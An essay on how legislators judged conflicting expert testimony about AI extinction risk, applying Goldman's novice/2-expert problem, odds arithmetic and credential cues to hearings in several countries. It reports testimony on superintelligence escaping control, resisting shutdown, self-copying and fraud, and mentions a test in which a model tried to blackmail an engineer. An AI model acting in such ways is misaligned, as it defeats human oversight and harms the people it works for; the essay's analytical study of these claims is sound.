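# How legislators judged conflicting expert testimony on AI extinction risk

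## The hearings, the disagreement, and the problem of choosing between experts

Since 2023, legislators in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and elsewhere have heard testimony on whether advanced artificial intelligence could kill all humans. The witnesses have included computer scientists, company executives and people who have left AI companies. Some hearings focused on this question, but it more often came up in sessions on jobs, elections or competition with China. The witnesses disagreed, and some of the field's most honored researchers are on each side.

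Few lawmakers could settle the technical question themselves. At a hearing in September 2024, Senator Dick Durbin of Illinois began his questions by asking forgiveness for being a "liberal arts lawyer" (transcript in Hendrix 2024, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Such lawmakers can still look for credibility cues, which are signs other than the argument itself that help a non-expert decide which expert to believe. A cue might be a prize, a job title, a financial stake, an alarming demonstration of a machine before the committee, an earlier prediction that came true, or the number of other experts who agree.

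### What the claim says

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody yet knows how to control such a system. Developers train today's models on data instead of designing each part, so they can give a model goals only approximately. A superintelligent system whose goals were slightly off might take the resources that people need to stay alive and use them for its own purposes, even if it didn't hate anyone. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the Université de Montréal, made roughly this argument to the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee in early 2026, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. He added that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. Anthony Aguirre,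 a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the same committee that progress could be fast because AI that can do AI research could improve itself, and that its developers would not control the result for long.

Speakers often combine the claim that AI could cause human extinction with broader claims. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators in September 2024 that many people inside the leading companies think the technology could, at the extreme, cause "literal human extinction". William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI that February, warned on the same panel of "catastrophic harm", giving cyberattacks and new biological weapons as examples. Those could kill many people but leave most of humanity alive. "Existential" risk is broader still, since many writers use it to cover a permanent loss of human control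 as well as extinction. A lawmaker who hears all three terms together can easily think the witnesses made the same claim.

### Who holds which view

Krueger, Aguirre and Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the Future of Life Institute, think extinction is likely enough to act on now. Krueger put superintelligence about five years away and asked for an international slowdown or pause. Aguirre asked Canada to prohibit superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and the public accepts it. According to openparliament.ca, he told members that many of the people building these systems put the odds of disaster at 10% to 20%. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, shares their view. When Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked him to rate his concern about superintelligence from one to ten, he answered "Eleven" (*Human rights and the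 regulation of AI*, 2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, also agrees. Aaron Scher of the institute told TVW, Washington State's public-affairs broadcaster, that the median AI researcher in a survey by the group AI Impacts saw about a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all". The survey's question was broader, covering extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

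Some heads of AI companies accept that the danger is real and build the systems anyway. Sam Altman of OpenAI once described superhuman machine intelligence as probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Senator Richard Blumenthal read that line back to him at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing in May 2023 (Hendrix, 2023, *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Oversight of AI*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the same subcommittee in July 2023 that his written testimony covered long-term risks from models that might threaten humanity. In his spoken testimony he focused on the nearer danger of biological misuse, and said he would not have founded the company unless he thought the benefits could outweigh the risks.

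Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, disagrees with them. He has argued that the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown, and he told TVW that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, told senators in May 2023 that AI as capable as people was not close, perhaps fifty years off, but that he was alarmed by the unreliable systems already on the market. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, told the British committee that he was more skeptical about superintelligence and rated his worry at "a four or a five". He asked members not to let his rating stop them from listening to people who would put theirs at eleven.

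Other critics say that talk of doomsday distracts from the harms AI is already causing and may produce rules that favor the largest companies over smaller rivals. TVW attributes this view to "some skeptics" without naming them, though LeCun's worry about central control is similar to the concern about large companies. At the hearings, witnesses mostly raised this objection indirectly, by talking about other subjects. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher and co-author of a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, spoke about data, documentation and foreseeable harms to users in her opening statement at the September 2024 hearing, and did not mention extinction. Her statement shows which problems she thinks need work, but not that she thinks the extinction claim is false.

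A witness could also oppose slowing down while taking no position on extinction. Thomas Mahnken, a defense analyst, told a House committee in June 2025 that nobody could reliably predict how the AI competition with China would develop, and that America could lose it by letting its fears slow it down (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, 2025). A legislator might accept everything Krueger said about control and still side with Mahnken, reasoning that China will build the technology regardless. Krueger answers that the race is not inevitable, because so few factories make the necessary chips that governments could shut off the supply.

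The sides disagree about whether anyone will build superintelligence soon, whether its makers could control it, whether rival countries could agree to stop, and whether time spent on the question takes attention away from people who are suffering harm today. Legislators have some basis for judging the last two, which are matters of diplomacy and priorities, but they depend on experts for the first two.

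### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the legislators' predicament two decades earlier in *Experts* (2001), where he called it the novice/2-expert problem. A layperson must choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other, and has no opinions in the field that they trust enough to use. A scientist judging another scientist is better off because she can compare the other's statements with what she already believes. Goldman calls a statement esoteric when the novice cannot check whether it is true, and exoteric when the novice can. "Nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system" is esoteric, even though any member of parliament can understand it.

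Goldman then names five sources of evidence that a novice could use to judge between experts. Most of the cues that lawmakers mention in public fall under one of them.

Goldman first considers how the experts argue with each other. A novice can rarely judge their premises but can watch how they respond to each other. If one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves the rebuttals unanswered, that is some sign that the first knows more, though he warns that coached witnesses and practiced debaters can look better informed than they are. Hearings seldom give novices such a debate to watch. Witnesses read short statements, and then members take turns questioning them, in seven-minute rounds at the Senate hearing of May 2023 and five-minute rounds at that of September 2024. When Tegmark, testifying by video link, raised his hand to join an exchange between Aguirre and a member of the Canadian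 committee, the chair told him to wait for his turn or a direct question. Marcus had more success in May 2023, when he volunteered that Altman had not yet told the senators his worst fear.

The next source of evidence is agreement among other experts, and its value depends on how they came to agree. Goldman gives the example of a guru with slavish followers, where the agreement of a hundred followers gives a listener no more evidence than the guru's word alone.

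Appraisals by "meta-experts" come next, most commonly in the form of formal credentials. Goldman treats a credential as a kind of indirect agreement, because the people who award a degree or a post certify that the holder has mastered the methods and basic facts they consider fundamental. A credential is therefore good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence on a question that divides the certifiers. Lawmakers rely on credentials most visibly when they introduce witnesses. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal called the July 2023 panel one of the most distinguished he had seen in Congress.

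An expert's interests and biases are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman cites a medical study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri used similar reasoning in September 2024 when he said that the executives who had testified always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said. Goldman also describes a subtler bias that affects a whole research community, because certain viewpoints are missing from it or because its members overstate their findings to attract funds. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal member of the Canadian committee, raised a similar concern when she noted that it had heard from only one woman and asked whether women researchers saw the risks differently. The incentive to overstate findings applies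 to people who raise money for AI safety research as well as to those who raise it for AI products.

Goldman suggests that the last source, an expert's track record, may be the best. Most people alive in 2000 could not tell whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. A statement that only experts can evaluate when it is made can later become one that anyone can check, and a novice who sees someone repeatedly get such statements right may infer expertise. Predictions of extinction are hard to test this way. If they come true, nobody will be left to check them, and until then the warners can say that the dangerous systems do not exist yet. Lawmakers have to look instead at the warners' smaller predictions, about what AI would be able to do by a certain year, and assume that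 skill at those carries over to predicting extinction.

Demonstrations can be added to Goldman's list, which he did not mean to be exhaustive. Blumenthal opened the May 2023 hearing with a recording that sounded like him but was a software clone of his voice reading words written by ChatGPT. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, played a news clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, then a scene from *The Matrix*. At the same hearing, according to the blogger thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Representative Neal Dunn asked about a test in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer. A demonstration lets everyone in the room check one particular fact. The audience in May 2023 could hear for themselves that voice cloning worked, but they still had to trust an expert about whether it has anything to do with extinction.

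### How much a cue is worth

Probability theory offers a way to say how far any of these cues ought to move somebody. It uses odds, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are what a person believed before the testimony, and the posterior odds are what they should believe after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of hearing that testimony if the claim is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if the claim is false.

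Suppose a senator gives a 10% chance to the claim that superintelligence built with present methods would escape control. A professor testifies that it would. The senator guesses that such a professor would give this warning 80% of the time if the claim were true and 40% of the time if it were false, since people also sound alarms out of temperament or habit. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18%. If the senator assigns the same percentages to a second professor, who reached the same view independently, the odds double again to 4:9, or about 31%. If the second professor instead takes his opinions from the first, he would agree whether or not the claim were true, so his likelihood ratio is 1 and the senator should stay at 18%. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation works with others.

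Goldman proves a stronger result than the one about blind followers. The second expert need not copy the first every time. He might agree on only 80% or 40% of occasions and still add nothing, provided that he is just as likely to agree when the first expert is wrong as when the first expert is right. In symbols, with X(H) for the first expert believing hypothesis H and Y(H) for the second expert believing it, the second opinion adds support only if

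P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) > P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

Agreement counts when the second expert would have had some chance of catching the first one's mistake, for example by running his own experiment or checking the first expert's reasoning for errors. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to decide, but he denies that dependent opinions are always worthless. He argues that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing. If Coady is right, a lawmaker cannot dismiss a long list of signatures merely because the signatories learned the view from one another.

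By the same formula, some popular cues are weak evidence. A cloned voice would sound equally convincing whether superintelligence is easy or impossible to control, so its likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1. No formula removes the senator's need for some of the expertise they lack, because guessing how often a professor would raise a false alarm requires knowing something about how AI researchers form their opinions.

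### Who sat on the same panel

Goldman's novice has both experts in view at once. The legislators usually did not.

| Date | Body | Witnesses | Did the panel split over extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2023 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Christina Montgomery (IBM), Gary Marcus (New York University) | Mildly: Marcus thought human-level AI far off, and Altman warned of "significant harm to the world" |
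| July 25, 2023 | Same subcommittee | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (Université de Montréal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | No: Blumenthal found warnings in the testimony of all three |
| September 19, 2023 | US Senate Intelligence Committee | Yann LeCun (Meta), Benjamin Jensen (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Jeffrey Ding (George Washington University) | No opposing pair: LeCun was the only AI researcher |
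| September 17, 2024 | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Helen Toner (Georgetown), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (formerly Meta), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google) | In emphasis: Toner and Saunders stressed future systems, Harris and Mitchell present ones |
| June 25, 2025 | US House China committee | Thomas Mahnken (Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments), Mark Beall (AI Policy Network), Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Over priorities: Beall warned of losing control, Mahnken of slowing down |
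| December 17, 2025 | UK Joint Committee on Human Rights | Ethan Mollick (Wharton), Roman Yampolskiy (Louisville) | Yes, politely: "Eleven" against "a four or a five" |
| Early 2026 | Canadian House of Commons ethics committee | David Krueger (Université de Montréal), Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark (Future of Life Institute) | No: all three warned of it |

The British session is the clearest case of two witnesses answering the same question about superintelligence differently, and even there the less worried witness told members to heed the other. In Washington, the sharper disagreement was between witnesses at separate hearings. Bengio warned the Judiciary subcommittee in July 2023. Eight weeks later, the Intelligence Committee heard from LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. His opening remarks covered the benefits of sharing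 AI models openly, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The official records list five senators as present for Bengio and fourteen for LeCun, with only Jon Ossoff of Georgia on both lists. Anyone else who wanted to compare the two laureates' views had to rely on a transcript, a staff memo or a meeting elsewhere.

Witnesses at the House China hearing disagreed about what to do. Beall asked for a classified program to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and for a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems looked imminent. But he and Mahnken both wanted America to win the race. Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, took a position between theirs, arguing that the United States can win but that winning is not enough unless it gets safety right. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions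 of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that the common ground was American leadership and federal rules the public could trust.

These arrangements matter when a lawmaker treats agreement among witnesses as a reason to believe them. If three witnesses all warn of extinction, their agreement may reflect opinion in the field or the choice of whom to invite. In the Canadian case, two of the three worked for the same organization.

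### What a transcript can and cannot reveal

Hearing transcripts show which questions members asked, how the chair introduced each witness, and whom members praised or rebuked. They are therefore good evidence of stated cues, the signs that lawmakers publicly offered as reasons to take someone seriously. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the British committee, held up a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that he had never heard of the author and that the actor Stephen Fry recommended the book. Fry's name was the cue. It is unclear whether Fry's endorsement influenced Swayne's opinion, since Swayne had read only the introduction and his tone seemed playful.

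A lawmaker actually relied on a cue if, without it, he would have believed or done something else. Courtesy makes this hard to detect. Blumenthal praised the witnesses who gave warnings in July 2023, and Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, greeted LeCun that September as "one of the real pioneers of machine learning". Chairs praise nearly every witness, whether or not they are persuaded, so praise is almost no evidence of persuasion. Rebukes are a little more informative because they are rarer, though a senator who scolds an executive may already have disliked the company.

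Much of the persuading may also happen outside hearings. According to Hendrix, Blumenthal told the September 2024 hearing that Altman had once assured him in his office that safeguards would prevent the dangers. Warner mentioned in his opening remarks that he had hosted roundtables and that colleagues were running AI forums, "closed and open", with the Senate majority leader. Staff read the prepared testimony and often draft the questions, and constituents write to their legislators.

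Blumenthal's language about extinction risk plainly changed in 2023, but it is hard to tell why. In May he read out Altman's sentence about the continued existence of humanity and suggested that Altman may have had jobs in mind, which were Blumenthal's own "biggest nightmare". Ten weeks later he opened the next hearing by warning of dangers that might include human extinction. He described the witnesses' testimony as objective and fact-based, and said that many other experts with first-hand knowledge had raised the same threat. By then he had read the written statements of Amodei, Bengio and Russell, and people at home in Connecticut had kept telling him that AI was "scary". At the end of May, Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers had also signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Any of these could have prompted the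 change, and so could something that Altman or a staff member said in private.

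## Credentials: prizes, posts and famous names

A witness's standing is the easiest credibility cue to find in the record, because chairs introduce their witnesses aloud and usually explain why each one deserves attention. Members often name the same people and prizes later when they want to persuade colleagues.

### How chairs introduced their witnesses

In his opening statement in July 2023, Blumenthal described Bengio as one of the "godfathers of AI", a nickname that the press gives to Bengio, Hinton and LeCun. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he then credited Bengio with pioneering many of the discoveries behind modern AI. He listed Bengio's professorship and the institute he founded in Montreal, and apologized for not reading out the awards, which "would probably take the rest of the afternoon". The next day, his office's press release, *Blumenthal Questions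 Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, used the nickname again but gave the other two witnesses only their job titles.

Stuart Russell's list of credentials was also long: a first-class physics degree from Oxford, a doctorate from Stanford, a named chair at Berkeley and a past adjunct post in neurological surgery. He also directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI, the credential most relevant to extinction, which came somewhere in the middle of the list. He told the senators that for a decade he had mostly worked on how people could keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. That makes him more of a specialist on the question than most prize-winners. But he founded the center himself, so his post there shows what he studies and is little evidence that other scientists accept his answers.

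Lord Alton of Liverpool, who chairs Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, introduced Yampolskiy and Mollick at about equal length in December 2025. He said Yampolskiy had tenure, ran a cybersecurity laboratory and had published over 300 scholarly works. Mollick, he said, held a distinguished post at Wharton, had published in leading journals, had appeared on *Time* magazine's list of influential people in AI and had written a bestseller. These credentials did not help members judge which professor was right about superintelligence, since both men were accomplished and Alton mentioned nothing that either had correctly predicted.

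### Names from outside the room

Before introducing either witness, Alton read out a prediction by the late physicist Stephen Hawking that artificial intelligence would redesign itself ever faster and that humans "couldn't compete". Alton said the committee wondered what this meant for the human race. Hawking was famous for his work on black holes and died more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. His argument may still be right, and Aguirre made a similar one to the Canadian committee. Hawking's support is some evidence that the argument has no obvious flaw, but it is much weaker evidence about what present methods of building AI will lead to.

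At the same session, Sir Desmond Swayne cited Stephen Fry, who had no scientific standing. On the back of Yudkowsky's book, Fry calls it the most important he has read for years and says that he wants to stand over political and corporate leaders until they have read it. Swayne called Fry one of "our great characters and sages" and promised to read the rest over the weekend. The book had reached Swayne as unsolicited mail, so the endorsement may have kept him from ignoring it. Yudkowsky is self-taught and holds no university post, so a clerk choosing witnesses by academic credentials would probably never have chosen him.

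Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, relied on a warning from Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service. Fairfax opened a short debate in January 2026 with a formal question that quoted McCallum on "potential future risks" from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the record of debates. When Fairfax quoted the warning again in his speech, he left out the words "potential future". He then asked the government to recognize publicly that superintelligence poses an extinction threat, although McCallum did not mention extinction in the words Fairfax quoted.

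As head of MI5, McCallum sees secret intelligence, which can cover what hostile states are doing with AI today but not how machines that nobody has built yet will behave. His remark is decent evidence that serious people in government think the possibility worth mentioning, but it hardly helps anyone estimate how likely it is. Others in the debate read the remark in opposite ways. Baroness Harding, a Conservative, spoke of fears that the technology could get out of control, "expressed by the head of MI5 no less". Lord Leong, answering for the government, said the warning was about responsibility, not panic or science fiction.

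Fairfax had worried about AI for decades before he offered McCallum's warning to others as a reason for concern, so his own view did not come from MI5. He told the other peers that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, after reading *The Silicon Idol*, a book by an Oxford astrophysicist. He also thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for helping him prepare the speech.

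Scientific honors came up repeatedly in the same debate. Lord Goldsmith said that winners of Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards were warning of extinction, and that nobody could dismiss them as "Luddites or technophobes". Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was more skeptical, citing "many experts" who saw a great deal of hype and others who thought that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never reach human-level intelligence on their own. She named none of them, though LeCun holds a similar view and has a Turing Award.

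Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont went furthest in deferring to famous experts. On December 2, 2026, he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He quoted Hinton's view that humanity may be "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence" and Bengio's that "We're playing with fire". UA.News' *US Senator Sanders calls AI an emergency* adds that he stressed how many decades the two had worked on the technology. Yeni Safak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech* called Hinton a "Nobel Prize-winning physicist". Hinton did win the 2024 prize in physics, but he is a computer scientist who won it for work on neural networks. A reader could easily mistake him for a physicist from outside the field who had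 become alarmed about AI.

Sanders had made up his mind before the speech. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), he had already introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and planned to reintroduce it in January. The names he chose are therefore better evidence of whom he expected senators and voters to respect than of how he formed his own opinion.

### When the famous names disagree

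Advice to listen to the experts is useful only if the experts agree. Two years earlier, politicians on both sides of a California bill had followed that advice and reached opposite conclusions. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most powerful models to take precautions against disasters such as the use of AI to make chemical, nuclear or biological weapons. The bill was more about catastrophe than extinction, but the same people argued over it.

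In August 2024 Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed SB 1047 in a statement that relied on the standing of Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had just criticized the bill in *Fortune*. The California Chamber of Commerce publicized Li's article under the headline *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*. Senator Wiener's office responded with a press release noting that the two most cited AI researchers supported the bill. Those researchers, Hinton and Bengio, are both known as "godfathers of AI".

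According to CalChamber's summary, Li objected that the bill's penalties and its restrictions on open-source development (the free sharing of models and code) would stifle innovation and harm the weaker parts of the industry. She has some relevant experience, because she co-directs a university institute and universities depend on shared models. But whether a law will drive away investment is mainly a question for economists and lawyers, and citation counts are no better a guide to it than her post is. Her objection also leaves open how likely the disasters are. A legislator comparing Li with Hinton and Bengio would have been weighing a claim about business against a claim about danger, and all three could have been right.

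Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of California's Assembly, that testimony at a hearing in October 2023 had "directly contradicted" many of the bill's assumptions. They cited Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, using her appearance before Congress as a credential with California's legislators.

The Turing Award is a cleaner test of credentials than the fight over SB 1047, because Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared it for the same work. *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (LeCun, 2023), given to the Senate Intelligence Committee, quotes the award citation, which credits the three with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" in deep neural networks, the programs behind today's chatbots, which learn from examples by adjusting very large numbers of internal settings. LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about extinction risk, and the prize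 gives a senator no more reason to trust Bengio than LeCun.

The odds formula from the previous section shows how little is left. Take the same senator, again starting at 10%, and suppose that a laureate's warning doubles the odds while a laureate's denial halves them. If the three reached their views independently, the result is

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 1/2 = 2/9,

or about 18%, which is where a single professor's warning left the senator before. If Hinton and Bengio hold their view for the same reasons, so that the second warning adds nothing, the sum is 1/9 × 2 × 1/2 = 1/9, and the senator is back at 10%. A senator who trusts LeCun less because he worked for Meta may be right to, but at that point he is judging by employment instead of by the prize.

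The laureates were closer on technical matters than this suggests. In his written statement for the July 2023 hearing, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) wrote that all three, including LeCun, now thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive within a few years to a couple of decades. He added that he and LeCun, unlike Hinton, thought the field was still missing something to do with reasoning. Eight weeks later LeCun gave senators no date. He described the best systems as "quite far" from human intelligence and weak at reasoning, and pointed out that a child can learn to clear a table and load a dishwasher while robots cannot. The two accounts are compatible, since systems "quite far" from human intelligence could still reach it within twenty years. LeCun's statement did not mention loss of control, so senators who read both documents could not have learned from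 them why he thought Bengio's fears were exaggerated.

Bengio and LeCun contradicted each other on policy. Bengio told Blumenthal that governments should stop companies from releasing more large pretrained models, because anyone can cheaply retrain such a model for a harmful purpose. LeCun told the Intelligence Committee that industry should build on an openly shared model, because outsiders could find and fix its faults, though he allowed that not every model should be open.

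Warner introduced LeCun much more briefly than Blumenthal had introduced Bengio, and did not mention his Turing Award. LeCun also left it out of his opening remarks, in which he mentioned his New York University professorship before his job at Meta. Another witness, Jeffrey Ding, alluded to the award in a passing joke about "Nobel Prize of computing winners", according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's transcript. Still, LeCun's standing had already gained him access to Warner, who mentioned that they had previously discussed where AI falls short of the loftiest claims made for it.

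None of this kept Warner from challenging LeCun. The senator had warned that he was going to "come at" him, and said that talk of democratizing access reminded him of the social media companies, which had promised to work out the guardrails later. LeCun replied that AI models were basic infrastructure, like the software that runs the internet, where open systems had won because they were safer and easier to adapt. Warner said, respectfully, that he saw immediate dangers to elections and financial markets. He then turned to Ding, a political scientist, who agreed that openness helps a technology spread but doubted that it was the best way to limit harm from powerful models. Ding preferred OpenAI's arrangement, in which outsiders use a model through a controlled connection and the company can set rules.

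Warner could push back because he had chosen a subject he knew. He had watched Congress fail to regulate social media, and he could ask whether the same thing would happen again without understanding neural networks. If LeCun had told him that a superintelligent system would be easy to control, Warner would have had no comparable experience to draw on.

### Building a technology and forecasting it

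The laureates' disagreement matters more because their prize doesn't certify skill at forecasting. They won it for making neural networks work. Predicting what such networks will be able to do in ten years, and what people and governments will do with them, takes different skills.

The laureates' testimony gives reason to doubt that the first skill carries over to the others. Bengio told senators that he used to expect human-level AI in a few decades to a century, and that the jump in ability from training on more data with more computing power had surprised him. LeCun wrote that the success of large language models had surprised him too. Both men had spent their careers on the underlying methods, yet neither foresaw what those methods would produce within a few years. Both underestimated the pace of progress, which gives lawmakers some reason to distrust confident statements that a capability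 is far away, but no comparable reason to believe that the resulting machines will escape control.

Mollick told the British committee that in 2022 some of the world's best forecasters put the chance of an AI system winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, while people inside the field put it at 8%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard in 2025. The insiders had given this outcome about three and a half times the probability that the forecasters did (8 / 2.3), so technical knowledge helped on this question, but not much, since the insiders also thought the result very unlikely. The question also suited insiders because it was only about what a machine can do.

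The makers of an AI system seem to have less of an advantage in predicting how it will affect society. Mollick told the committee that he had spoken to the people behind ChatGPT, and that they had "no idea" it would disrupt education and had not expected it to affect medicine. These effects appeared among ordinary users within a year or two of the chatbot's release. A forecast of extinction has to predict far more, and further ahead.

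Blumenthal quoted a 1933 remark, taken from Russell's written testimony, in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Blumenthal took this as proof that people underestimate human ingenuity. It also counts against relying on credentials, as he had done minutes earlier when he presented his witnesses as true experts and recited their honors. Rutherford had a Nobel Prize and knew as much about the atomic nucleus as anyone alive, yet he was badly wrong about its potential as a source of power.

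Computer scientists do have something to offer on extinction, though, because it is not purely a social forecast. Bengio began his argument within his field. He compared giving a goal to an AI system with writing a contract: nobody can foresee every circumstance, so the other party can follow the wording and still defeat the purpose. An AI system might also work out that it cannot reach its goal if somebody switches it off, and resist. Bengio called this "sound and real computer science", and his prize is some reason to trust him on it. He then considered whether a superhuman system could copy itself to other computers, earn money through fraud, pay people to carry out tasks, recruit criminal gangs and manipulate elections. Expertise in machine learning gives him little advantage over a senator in judging the part about criminal gangs. Bengio handled these questions with some care, asking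 whether each step would be impossible and answering that this is hard to guarantee. This claim is weaker than a prediction, so accepting it takes less faith in his foresight. He also conceded a lot of uncertainty about the most extreme risks and said that he leaned toward prudence.

He was less careful elsewhere. The press release from Senator Blumenthal's office quotes him as saying that, by "my calculation", the right regulation and related measures could cut the probability of a rogue AI appearing by "maybe a factor of 100". The release does not explain how he reached that figure. A Turing Award does not show that its winner can estimate how unwritten laws would affect machines that do not yet exist, and no other credential does either. When the British committee asked Yampolskiy for a ten-year outlook, he referred it to prediction markets, where people bet on future events.

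### What standing is good for

The best defense of credentials as a cue is more modest than the one Sanders made. A committee has room for only two or three witnesses, and many people ask to testify, including some who have invented their facts. A witness with a professorship or a major prize is far more likely to know how current systems work and to lose the respect of colleagues if caught saying something false about them. Checking for such credentials is a quick and fairly good test for a staff member who has a week to fill a panel.

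Prizes also help show whether people fear AI only because they don't understand it. That is a reasonable suspicion, since people often fear new technologies for that reason, but Hinton and Bengio also believe that AI might kill everybody. Their standing is strong evidence that the belief isn't confined to the ignorant, which is the sound part of Goldsmith's remark about Luddites, but it is much weaker evidence that the belief is true. LeCun's award likewise makes it hard to say that skeptics simply haven't understood the technology.

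The filter makes two kinds of mistake. It would have excluded Yudkowsky, whose book Yampolskiy told Swayne to read, and it admits eminent people speaking about matters they have not studied. A committee can reduce the second kind by asking which questions a credential covers. Baroness Harding proposed a similar approach in the Lords debate. She recalled the 1982 to 1984 inquiry into human fertilization and embryology, led by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which recommended a fourteen-day limit on research with human embryos. The rule has lasted forty years. Harding wanted ethicists, philosophers and social scientists to decide what AI ought to do, since the government's AI Security Institute studies only what models currently do. However, Warnock's inquiry could argue about ethics because scientists broadly agreed on what an embryo was and how long they could keep one alive, whereas AI researchers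 still disagree about whether anyone could control a superintelligent system.

Some witnesses also told the committee where their knowledge ended. Mollick did this several times, despite Alton's generous introduction. When asked for good examples of regulation, he said he was not a regulatory expert. On superintelligence, he said that he had less to say and could not dismiss the small chance of "massively destructive" systems, but that he had no way to measure that chance and did not know enough to predict it precisely. Yampolskiy did it once, when he left the economic effects of automation to his colleague. Alton thanked Mollick for "a very honest and candid reply".

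Mollick's disclaimers, unlike the introduction, showed members which of his statements had research behind them. He spoke at length about work and education, citing figures, but on extinction he deferred to the more worried side. He was the only witness who doubted that superintelligence was coming, and he had just told members that he was the wrong person to ask. This was fair to Yampolskiy, but it left the committee with no advocate for the skeptical view.

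## Company employment and financial interest

A senator who trusts LeCun less than Bengio because LeCun worked for Meta is judging them by financial interest instead of prizes. Giving less weight to people who profit from what they say is harder than it seems, because witnesses from AI companies have both raised the alarm and played it down, and so have witnesses from universities.

| | Warned about losing control of AI | Reassured lawmakers, or worried less |
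|---|---|---|
| Worked for an AI company | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic (July 2023): autonomous models might threaten humanity in the long term | Christina Montgomery, chief privacy and trust officer of IBM (May 2023): "These systems are within our control today" |
| Held a university post | Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville (December 2025): "Eleven" on a scale of one to ten | Ethan Mollick, Wharton School (December 2025): "a four or a five" |

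The table groups people by employment because that is what lawmakers could see. A professor may own shares or advise companies, and a chief executive may own no shares. The statements in the right-hand column are also milder than they look. Montgomery, in the transcript published by Hendrix (2023), was describing that year's systems, and Mollick deferred to people who were more worried.

Each executive's view suits the employer, but that doesn't help a legislator decide which executive to believe, because anyone can invent a commercial motive for almost any statement. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, so a warning about careless development is good advertising. IBM sells AI to other businesses, and Montgomery asked Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology itself, which would probably have spared IBM a license for most of what it builds. If LeCun had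 warned of extinction in 2023, people could have said that Meta wanted its products to look powerful.

### Testimony against interest, or a sales pitch

Testimony against interest is a statement that goes against the speaker's own interests, and people often believe it more for that reason. Buyers would believe a carmaker that announced its own brakes might fail, because carmakers gain nothing from saying so. American courts use similar reasoning when they admit certain statements by people who cannot come to court. The statement must be so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. An executive who says his company's product could end humanity seems to be in the same position as the carmaker, since he may frighten his customers and provoke Congress into regulating his company.

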